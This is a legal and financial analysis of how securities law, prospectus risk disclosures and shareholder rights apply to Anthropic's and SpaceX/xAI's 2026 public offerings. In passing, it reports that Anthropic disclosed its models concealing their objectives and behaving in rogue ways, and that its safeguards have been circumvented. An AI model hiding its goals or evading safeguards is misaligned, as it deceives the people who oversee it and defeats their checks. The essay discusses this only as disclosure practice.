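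The financial details reveal more about the pressure on Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and $42 billion of notes connected with Broadcom's chips carry 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Mills puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue. With bills of this size, holding back its best model would be very expensive, so anyone assessing the company's safety promises should read the accounts as well as the risk factors.

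### SpaceX's warnings about xAI

SpaceX used only about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus for risk factors, though it had to cover rockets and satellite internet as well as AI. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises the company's warnings about regulation. SpaceX told investors that xAI faced particular risk from AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, and from its chatbot Grok's "Spicy" mode, which can produce sexual content.

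The public already knew these facts. The laws were published, and Grok's sexual images had caused an international scandal months before. The warning that regulators might act on them was general, though it named the laws and the product.

Each company decides which risks are material and can describe only the dangers it has found, so the two page counts don't show that xAI's models are safer than Anthropic's. Anthropic could write that its models conceal their objectives because its researchers had looked for this and published the results. A developer that ran fewer tests would know less and could honestly write a shorter list. Investor law punishes companies for misleading people about what they know, but it does little to make them find out more.

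### Was Anthropic candid enough?

Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a prospectus. Reuters found few companies, if any, that had warned investors their technology might cause human extinction. The prospectus, for an $81 billion offering, also makes the rare disclosure that Anthropic may become worse at telling whether its products are safe.

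Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He says the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

He is right about the sentence on extinction. In it, Anthropic reports that people have raised concerns, but gives neither its own opinion nor a probability. Readers would not learn from it that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The criticism is less fair to the passages on how the models behave, where Anthropic described things its own models had already done and conceded that its safeguards were "incomplete".

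Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, has a different complaint. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he points out that the prospectus covers harms only where they might cost Anthropic money. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills that can follow. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

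This description of the prospectus is accurate, but the fault is more in the law's purpose than in Anthropic's drafting. Anthropic even had to present its concern for safety as a risk, warning that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). That risk is real for shareholders whether or not the positions are good for the public.

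Chakravorti's proposal has some basis in existing law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic has so far described its efforts rather than its results. However, some of his examples would not belong in Anthropic's report because they concern other organisations' systems, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud.

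Investors did not seem to mind the warnings. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Buyers may have already allowed for the danger, or they may have thought that technology powerful enough to be dangerous would also be very profitable, but the price does not show which explanation is right.

### How a warning protects the company

Disclosing risk factors also gives a company a legal defence. If the chemicals company from the earlier example had warned in its prospectus that a leak could bankrupt it, shareholders who sued after a leak would struggle to argue that they hadn't been told, because the warning was part of the total mix of information when they bought their shares.

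Warnings also protect forecasts. Under the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a prediction is not misleading if the company accompanies it with specific warnings about what could go wrong. This doctrine can apply to a prospectus even though the statutory safe harbour does not. After the listing, the company can use the same risk factors to bring its new forecasts within the safe harbour. Lawyers therefore have good reasons to add warnings and hardly any to remove them.

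The protection does not cover false statements about the present. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic, whose San Francisco headquarters is in that circuit, seems to have written its prospectus with this rule in mind. It told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By including "have been", Anthropic admitted that this had already happened, which suggests that the threat of liability can make companies more honest in a prospectus.

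But the law rewards a company for listing every danger, not for explaining which ones worry it most. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The company publishes far more about its models than the law requires, and plaintiffs can compare each report with its other statements. A developer that wanted to reduce this legal risk could publish less about its safety research while keeping its general warnings.

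### A test case: what Anthropic's staff believed

Two reports about Anthropic's staff can help test how far the new liability goes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a greater than 10% chance of AI killing humans within the next decade. The Straits Times noted that a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, had expressed a similar view. On November 24, five days after trading began, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

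Neither report shows that Anthropic misled anyone. But suppose an investor who bought shares in the offering sued under Section 11, arguing that the company should have disclosed more.

A claim based on Hubinger's estimate would probably fail. The press had reported the estimate a month before Anthropic published the prospectus, and Amodei's was at least as high, so Hubinger's added little to the total mix of information available to investors. Anthropic had also disclosed that there were concerns within the company.

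An estimated 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction is a much stronger reason to worry about the world than to prefer one company's shares to another's. An investor who avoided Anthropic because of this risk and bought supermarket shares would lose those too if AI killed everyone. This complicates the question of materiality, because multiplying probability by magnitude, as the Supreme Court did in *Basic*, makes the risk enormously important. The estimate is more relevant to Anthropic in particular if it implies that governments will restrict AI, or that the company will have to stop selling its best models.

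The Axios report is more promising for a plaintiff because Anthropic cannot sell a model it cannot release. It had told investors that its revenue depended on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. If it expected to withhold its next major model for a year, a reasonable investor would want to know.

The harder part for the investor would be showing that something in the prospectus was untrue or misleading at the time of the sale. One candidate is a warning that, if Anthropic failed to manage certain risks, its ability to deploy its most advanced models "could be adversely affected". If managers had already decided that they could not safely release an important model, the word "could" might have misled investors. The SEC's rule on known trends might also have required Anthropic to disclose the decision, and Section 11 covers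 the omission of required facts. If managers were still testing the model and had not decided, the warning was accurate.

The employees' opinions would not settle this. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a company's sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. But the company does not have to mention every doubter, and the Court gave the example of one junior lawyer who disagrees with six senior colleagues. Disagreement from "many employees" goes well beyond that example, but it would still matter whether they worked on the models in question and what the people responsible for the decision thought.

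To get beyond the news report, the investor would need evidence of at least three things:

- The employees had reached their view before the sale, and not in the days between the sale and the article.
- They based it on test results or incidents that Anthropic's managers knew about, or on a decision the managers had made.
- Those facts went beyond what the company had disclosed about rogue behaviour, failing safeguards and the difficulty of testing.

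Anthropic's prior warnings would be its best defence on the last point, because they make it almost impossible to argue that investors thought its models were safe. They would be less useful against a claim about a specific undisclosed fact, such as a decision to cancel a release. Section 11 does not strictly require the second point, since a company can be liable for a false statement of fact that its managers believed. The second point matters here because the statements in question were mostly opinions and warnings, and whether those misled anyone depends on what the company knew.

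The investor would also need damages, which Section 11 limits. The calculation starts with the price the investor paid, capped at the offer price, and subtracts the value of the shares when the suit begins. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on the second day of trading, according to the German market report *KI-Debüt mit Dämpfer* (2026), which implies a price of about $88.91. The table compares that price with a hypothetical price of $70 for an investor who still holds the shares.

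| Price paid | Price when the suit begins | Investor's loss per share | Most that Section 11 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $88.91 | None | None |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $88.91 | $8.26 | None |
| $83 (offer price) | $70 | $13 | $13 |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $70 | $27.17 | $13 |

At a share price of $70, the damages on all 980 million shares could reach about $12.7 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the drop. Under Rule 10b-5, the investors would instead have to prove that the misstatement caused their loss. That would be unusually difficult because an event study normally needs months of earlier trading for comparison, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only three days before the Axios report.

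### Can shareholders sue together?

Section 11 deters companies mainly because investors can sue as a class. SpaceX has tried to prevent this with bylaws that bar its shareholders from bringing class actions and send some disputes to arbitration, where a private tribunal decides the case instead of a court.

For decades the SEC would not let a company go public with a mandatory arbitration clause. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026), a lawyer recalls that about thirty years ago SEC staff made one of his clients, a savings institution, remove an arbitration clause before it could sell shares. On September 17, 2025 (the date given by National Law Review), the agency announced that such clauses would no longer hold up a company's registration statement. It reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 law, generally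 requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, and that its own job was to make sure companies disclosed the clause. The SEC did not decide whether any particular clause was enforceable.

SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, was the first major company to use the new policy in a public offering. The law professor Mohsen Manesh explains the design in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). The bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. If that court rules that it has no power to hear a claim, the claim goes to arbitration. The result depends on which law the investor uses:

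| Claim | Where it ends up | How secure the ban on class actions is |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5, under the Exchange Act | Arbitration, because only federal courts can hear these claims and the bylaws do not send them there first | Stronger, because the Federal Arbitration Act supports it |
| Section 11, under the Securities Act | Texas Business Court | Weaker, because it has to stand without an arbitration agreement |

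The ban also protects the banks that sold the shares. Arbitrators must follow rules of evidence and give written reasons, so Manesh thinks the system is close to a federal lawsuit, except that it lacks class actions. But arbitration hearings are also normally private, so an investor who obtained xAI's internal safety tests might never present them in open court. Some of the tests could still become public if a court reviewed the award.

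Before the listing, pension funds objected in a letter that the arbitration rule "shields the company from the deterrents of sound judicial review" (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the restrictions might discourage lawsuits and make them more expensive. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expected someone to challenge the rules in court. They also saw a risk that SpaceX would face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if thousands of shareholders brought their own claims. To limit this, the bylaws put most similar claims on hold while the first goes ahead, but its result does not bind the other shareholders.

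Anthropic could not easily copy this system because it is incorporated in Delaware, as the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. Delaware forbids its companies to require arbitration of internal corporate claims, such as suits accusing directors of breaching their duties. A 2025 amendment also requires them to leave at least one court in the state open for other shareholder claims about the company's business, and lawyers generally read this requirement as covering securities fraud. A Delaware company that wanted to require arbitration would probably have to persuade a court that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's rule.

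Delaware does allow a milder restriction. In *Sciabacucchi* (2020), its highest court upheld charter provisions that require investors to bring Securities Act claims in federal court, as The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) explains. Investors bound by such a provision can still sue as a class and, if the case goes to trial, present their evidence in public.

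No investor suit against Anthropic had been reported by early December, two weeks after trading began. Under Section 11, buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered a misstatement or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. If an employee revealed in 2028 that a statement in the prospectus had been false, buyers could still sue. Neither SpaceX's bylaws nor Anthropic's charter can stop the SEC or a state attorney general from investigating sooner.

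## What large investors can find out and demand

Large investors can also question a company without suing it. Two Exxon shareholders used proposals for a shareholder vote to get the company to write the 2014 reports on carbon costs that New York later challenged in court. Filing such proposals is one of five main ways for investors to get information or put pressure on managers.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it yields | What the public sees |
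|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual information rights | Large investors in a private company | Accounts, budgets and sometimes a board seat | Almost nothing |
| Private meetings | In practice, the biggest shareholders | Managers' explanations, but usually no material secrets | Usually nothing |
| Inspection of books and records | Any shareholder of a Delaware company who has a proper purpose | Mainly board minutes and papers | Nothing, unless a lawsuit follows |
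| Shareholder proposals | Anyone who has held a few thousand dollars of a listed company's shares for long enough | A vote, and sometimes a report | The proposal, the board's reply, the result and any report |
| Votes on directors | Any shareholder with votes, though running rival candidates can cost millions | Seats on the board | The campaign and the result, but not what the directors learn |

In general, the more an investor can learn from one of these tools, the less the public sees.

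### Information rights in private companies

An investor that buys a large stake in a start-up usually signs an investors' rights agreement. The standard contract entitles it to receive regular financial statements and a budget, inspect records, and question managers. In return, the investor promises confidentiality. The company can refuse to share information with a competitor and can normally withhold trade secrets. An investor with enough bargaining power could also ask for the results of safety tests, but outsiders rarely see these contracts, so they can't tell whether any AI developer has agreed to that.

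Before Anthropic listed, its preferred shareholders (mostly outside investors) elected one of its seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an earlier charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so the public could see that investors had a limited veto but not what it covered.

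Directors can see far more than ordinary investors, but they have a duty to keep it confidential. Even a very large investor may not have a director on the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023, yet it learned that the board was firing Sam Altman only minutes before the announcement. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors", and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The pressure helped change who ran OpenAI, but it did not reveal what had worried the board. OpenAI published only a summary of the outside review that followed.

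A listing can give the public more information while leaving the largest investors with less than before. Investors' contractual information rights usually end when a company lists, because its public reports are supposed to replace them. Anthropic's outside investors also lost their separate board seat. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that, under the new structure, the general shareholder vote fills that seat and those of Dario and Daniela Amodei.

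### Private meetings and Regulation FD

Listed companies meet their big shareholders regularly, but since 2000 an SEC rule called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") has limited what they can say privately. A company that gives material non-public information to an analyst, or to a shareholder likely to trade on it, must also make it public, simultaneously if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was accidental. In 2022 AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle SEC charges that its staff had privately given analysts sales data to get them to lower their revenue forecasts.

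Suppose a pension fund asks Anthropic whether it has cancelled a model's release for safety reasons. If it has, and the cancellation is material, the company's lawful choices are to decline to answer, announce the cancellation to everyone, or tell the fund in confidence. A fund that accepts the information in confidence generally can't trade the shares until the news is public, so most funds would rather not hear it. The company's easiest course is to describe its procedures, such as which committee reviews the tests, and leave out the results.

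The rule stops favoured investors from trading on private tips. It does little to expose dangers, because a company can comply by saying nothing. It also doesn't apply to private companies, whose investors can receive as much confidential information as their contracts allow.

The SEC has also made it riskier for the biggest funds to press a company. An investor with more than 5% of a company's shares can file a short form, Schedule 13G, if it is not trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said an investor might lose this option if, for example, it told managers it would vote against directors unless the company adopted a certain policy. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, then briefly suspended their meetings with companies. They can still ask about AI risk, but they have to be careful about threatening to vote against directors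 over it.

### Inspecting a company's records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder in a listed or private company inspect its books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing by managers. The shareholder needs a "credible basis" for suspicion, which is much less than proof, and doesn't have to wait for the share price to fall. Start-ups often ask employees to waive this right when they receive shares.

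Facebook's shareholders used Section 220 to seek internal records after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2019 a Delaware judge ordered the company to hand them over, and the shareholders drew on them to sue its directors for failing to protect users' privacy. The case reached trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg testified. The public saw what the lawyers quoted in their complaint and what came out in one day of testimony.

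Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A shareholder can now normally get only formal records, such as minutes, papers given to the board and annual accounts. To get anything else, including most emails, the shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. This requirement doesn't apply if the company failed to keep the formal records. The company can also demand that the shareholder keep the records confidential.

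The change matters a good deal for dangers like the ones AI developers study. A shareholder could obtain an engineer's warning about a model if someone put it in a board paper, but probably not if it stayed in a chat between colleagues. New York's best documents against Exxon were planners' emails, which a shareholder would now struggle to get this way.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal, of up to 500 words, in the materials it sends shareholders before its annual meeting. Under thresholds the SEC set in 2020, the shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. Investors can still use them to bargain with the company, as they did in the agreement that led to Exxon's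 2014 reports. The board's written reply also puts the company on record about the risk, even if the proposal is defeated.

Shareholders have put several questions about AI to a vote at the largest technology companies:

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
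| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the same subject | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the risks of how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |

All four proposals failed, but the Meta and Alphabet results understate support among outside investors. Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of Meta's votes, so if he voted against the proposal, more than 40% of the remaining votes must have been in favour. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled about 51%. If they voted against, more than a third of the remaining votes must have been in favour.

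It is hard to trace any disclosure to these votes. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after about a fifth of votes backed a proposal on misinformation, but it had already promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish one. Meta has been less responsive. The Jerusalem Post noted that before its settlement with the states in August 2026, Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. None of the proposals in the table covered what the companies knew about the most extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon.

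Companies have also found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot. They can exclude a proposal for several reasons, most importantly that it concerns "ordinary business". Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they objected. The staff often objected if the proposal raised a major social question, but in February 2025 they began asking whether the question was significant for that particular company. In November 2025 they stopped assessing most requests for the season that ran to September 2026. A company could then get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, and the staff would not review its reasons.

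A shareholder can still sue to get an excluded proposal onto the ballot, but few small investors would pay for that. Atkins has also suggested that companies might exclude all advisory proposals, on the theory that Delaware law gives shareholders no right to make them. Many lawyers dispute this.

In January 2024 Exxon chose to sue Arjuna Capital, one of the investors behind the 2014 reports, in federal court over a proposal that the company cut emissions faster. Arjuna withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the suit until Arjuna promised not to submit another on the subject.

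### How Engine No. 1 won seats at Exxon

Shareholders can also replace directors. Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, owned about $40 million of Exxon's shares, or 0.02% of the company, when it put forward four candidates for the board. It argued that Exxon had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of the four to the twelve-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, another large fund manager, each backed at least some of the fund's candidates.

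The campaign succeeded largely because it focused on Exxon's years of poor returns, which gave even investors who didn't care about the climate a reason to vote for change. The results for the climate were mixed. In January 2022 Exxon announced that it aimed for net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, a target that excludes emissions from the fuel it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion.

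The new directors could see Exxon's internal plans but could not publish them. The public learned far more about the company's carbon costs from New York's failed lawsuit. Engine No. 1 owned almost no Exxon shares, but it could win by persuading other shareholders because each share had one vote. Shareholders in Anthropic and SpaceX cannot win that way.

### What an outsider could force at Anthropic

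Anthropic divides profits and votes among five classes of shares, as the cover of its prospectus explains:

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
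| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the general vote decides three of the seven board seats, and the founders' share also controls the outcome of shareholder proposals generally. An outside proposal that the founders opposed would therefore fail even if every other shareholder supported it. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

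There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Outsiders would still find it hard to replace the board quickly, because directors would then serve staggered three-year terms.

The trust fills the other four seats. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so shareholders have no say in who they are. The trustees advise the company and choose directors, but under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company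 decisions, which makes its formal power sound more direct than it is. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

Suppose a pension fund holds $1 billion of Class A shares and wants to see the safety tests behind the staff fears that Axios reported in November 2026. If the fund bought its shares in the offering, it must wait until November 2027 to submit a proposal, and the founders could defeat the proposal. The fund could ask for a meeting, but Regulation FD gives Anthropic a good reason to keep its answers general.

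Section 220 is more promising, because Anthropic is a Delaware company. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose minutes and papers are the kind of formal record a shareholder can still inspect. But the fund would need some sign that directors had ignored a serious warning or misled investors, because employees' fears alone are not evidence of wrongdoing. It would probably also have to keep the papers confidential.

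Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the fund could also sue over the directors' duty to balance financial and public interests. If the company is listed, Delaware allows this for a shareholder with as little as $2 million of shares. People who are harmed but own no shares cannot sue over this duty. Such a suit would be hard to win, since courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. The fund might get some documents in discovery, but it would have little chance of forcing Anthropic to publish its tests or stop a release.

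The same protection could help the public if Anthropic's leaders wanted to be candid. A board that doesn't fear its shareholders can publish an alarming result or delay a profitable model. Anthropic warned investors that it might make decisions against their financial interests. Whether the public benefits depends on the judgment of seven founders and a handful of trustees, whom outside investors can't replace or overrule.

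### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX gives outsiders even less power. Elon Musk holds about 85% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). His control has no end date, and only holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. The pension funds wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune that, "as a mathematical matter," he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

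The company has also used a 2025 Texas law to restrict shareholder proposals. To submit one, a shareholder must own 3% of the voting shares for six months, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Particle News reports that owning $1 million in stock also qualifies, which many funds could do. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which is harder. Everyone except Musk holds only about 15% combined, so a shareholder would have to ask Musk for his support.

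A shareholder who wants to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf also needs 3% of its shares, a stake worth more than $53 billion at the time of the listing. Texas restricts inspection of emails as well. Bruce Herbert said in The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". His investment firm won 49% of the vote for a proposal at Tesla in 2025.

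Even the right to sue over a misleading prospectus may help fewer investors than it seems to. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision involving Slack, a buyer must show that their own shares were among those sold under the prospectus. That is nearly impossible once insiders have sold older shares into the same market. Companies usually bar such sales for 180 days, but the Council calculated that SpaceX would allow large sales within two to three months.

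Investors had the most bargaining power before the listing, when SpaceX needed their money. On May 13, 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California pension fund CalPERS called SpaceX's terms "novel and extreme", according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). The Council, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, asked for changes in June. SpaceX went ahead, and its shares rose 19% on the first day. The law professor Ann Lipton told Reuters that most portfolio managers would find it "very difficult not to buy", because a fund without SpaceX could fall behind the market if the shares soared.

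### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

Amazon and Google have closer access to Anthropic than any pension fund does. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth roughly $200 billion. Seven other stakes came from a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering. The buyers in the private sale included Google again, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. None of these shares carries a general vote.

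Suppliers' influence comes from contracts that give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay rent on equipment. Zinner rightly cautions that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. But they give a supplier a reason to ask hard questions, because Anthropic might struggle to pay its bills if it had to withhold its best models.

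These companies may therefore learn things that other shareholders never hear. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, reported in January 2025 that AI partnerships could give cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information. But a cloud company that learned of a safety problem would have reasons to keep quiet. Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and publicizing a safety problem could reverse part of such a gain. Confidentiality terms would probably also forbid disclosure.

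Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models, so they might gain customers if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but a frightening discovery about one company's models could bring new regulation for all of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI, which makes them less likely to want a public argument about whether advanced AI is safe.

### Would diversified funds want disclosure?

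A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has a different interest, because it would bear part of any damage that an AI accident did to the whole economy. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon argued similarly about climate change that a diversified investor should want a polluter to cut its emissions, even at the expense of the polluter's profits, if the rest of the investor's portfolio gains more than the investor loses on the polluter.

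Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and all other listed companies are worth $60 trillion. The developer has hidden evidence of a flaw. Disclosing the evidence would force a delay that costs the developer $100 billion but prevents an accident. The accident would bankrupt the developer and destroy 5% of the value of all the other companies. One fund owns 5% of the developer and nothing else, while another owns 5% of every company.

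| Chance of the accident without disclosure | Expected loss for the fund that owns only the developer | Expected loss for the fund that owns everything | Cost of disclosure to either fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

At a 5% chance, the diversified fund should want disclosure and the other fund should not. At 1%, both would lose less on average if the developer said nothing, even though the expected damage to the rest of the market would be $30 billion. Neither calculation includes deaths or other harm that doesn't lower share prices.

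The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that only the developer's shares would fall. A safety delay at a leading developer could also hurt the companies that sell it chips and computing power, which are among the largest holdings in any broad fund. If their shares fell by another $100 billion, the diversified fund's loss would double to $10 billion, and it would no longer have a reason to want disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would in effect own a slice of the whole AI industry. A fund like that has a large financial stake in the industry's continued growth.

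If the truth is bound to come out, a fund that will hold the shares for decades gains little from delay, whereas an early investor planning to sell next month would prefer the bad news to come out later. But managers of long-term funds don't always act on long-term interests. Index fund managers compete on low fees, so they can't spend much on studying one company's models, and clients of rival funds would share the benefit if they did. They also face legal risk when they press a whole industry to change. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production.
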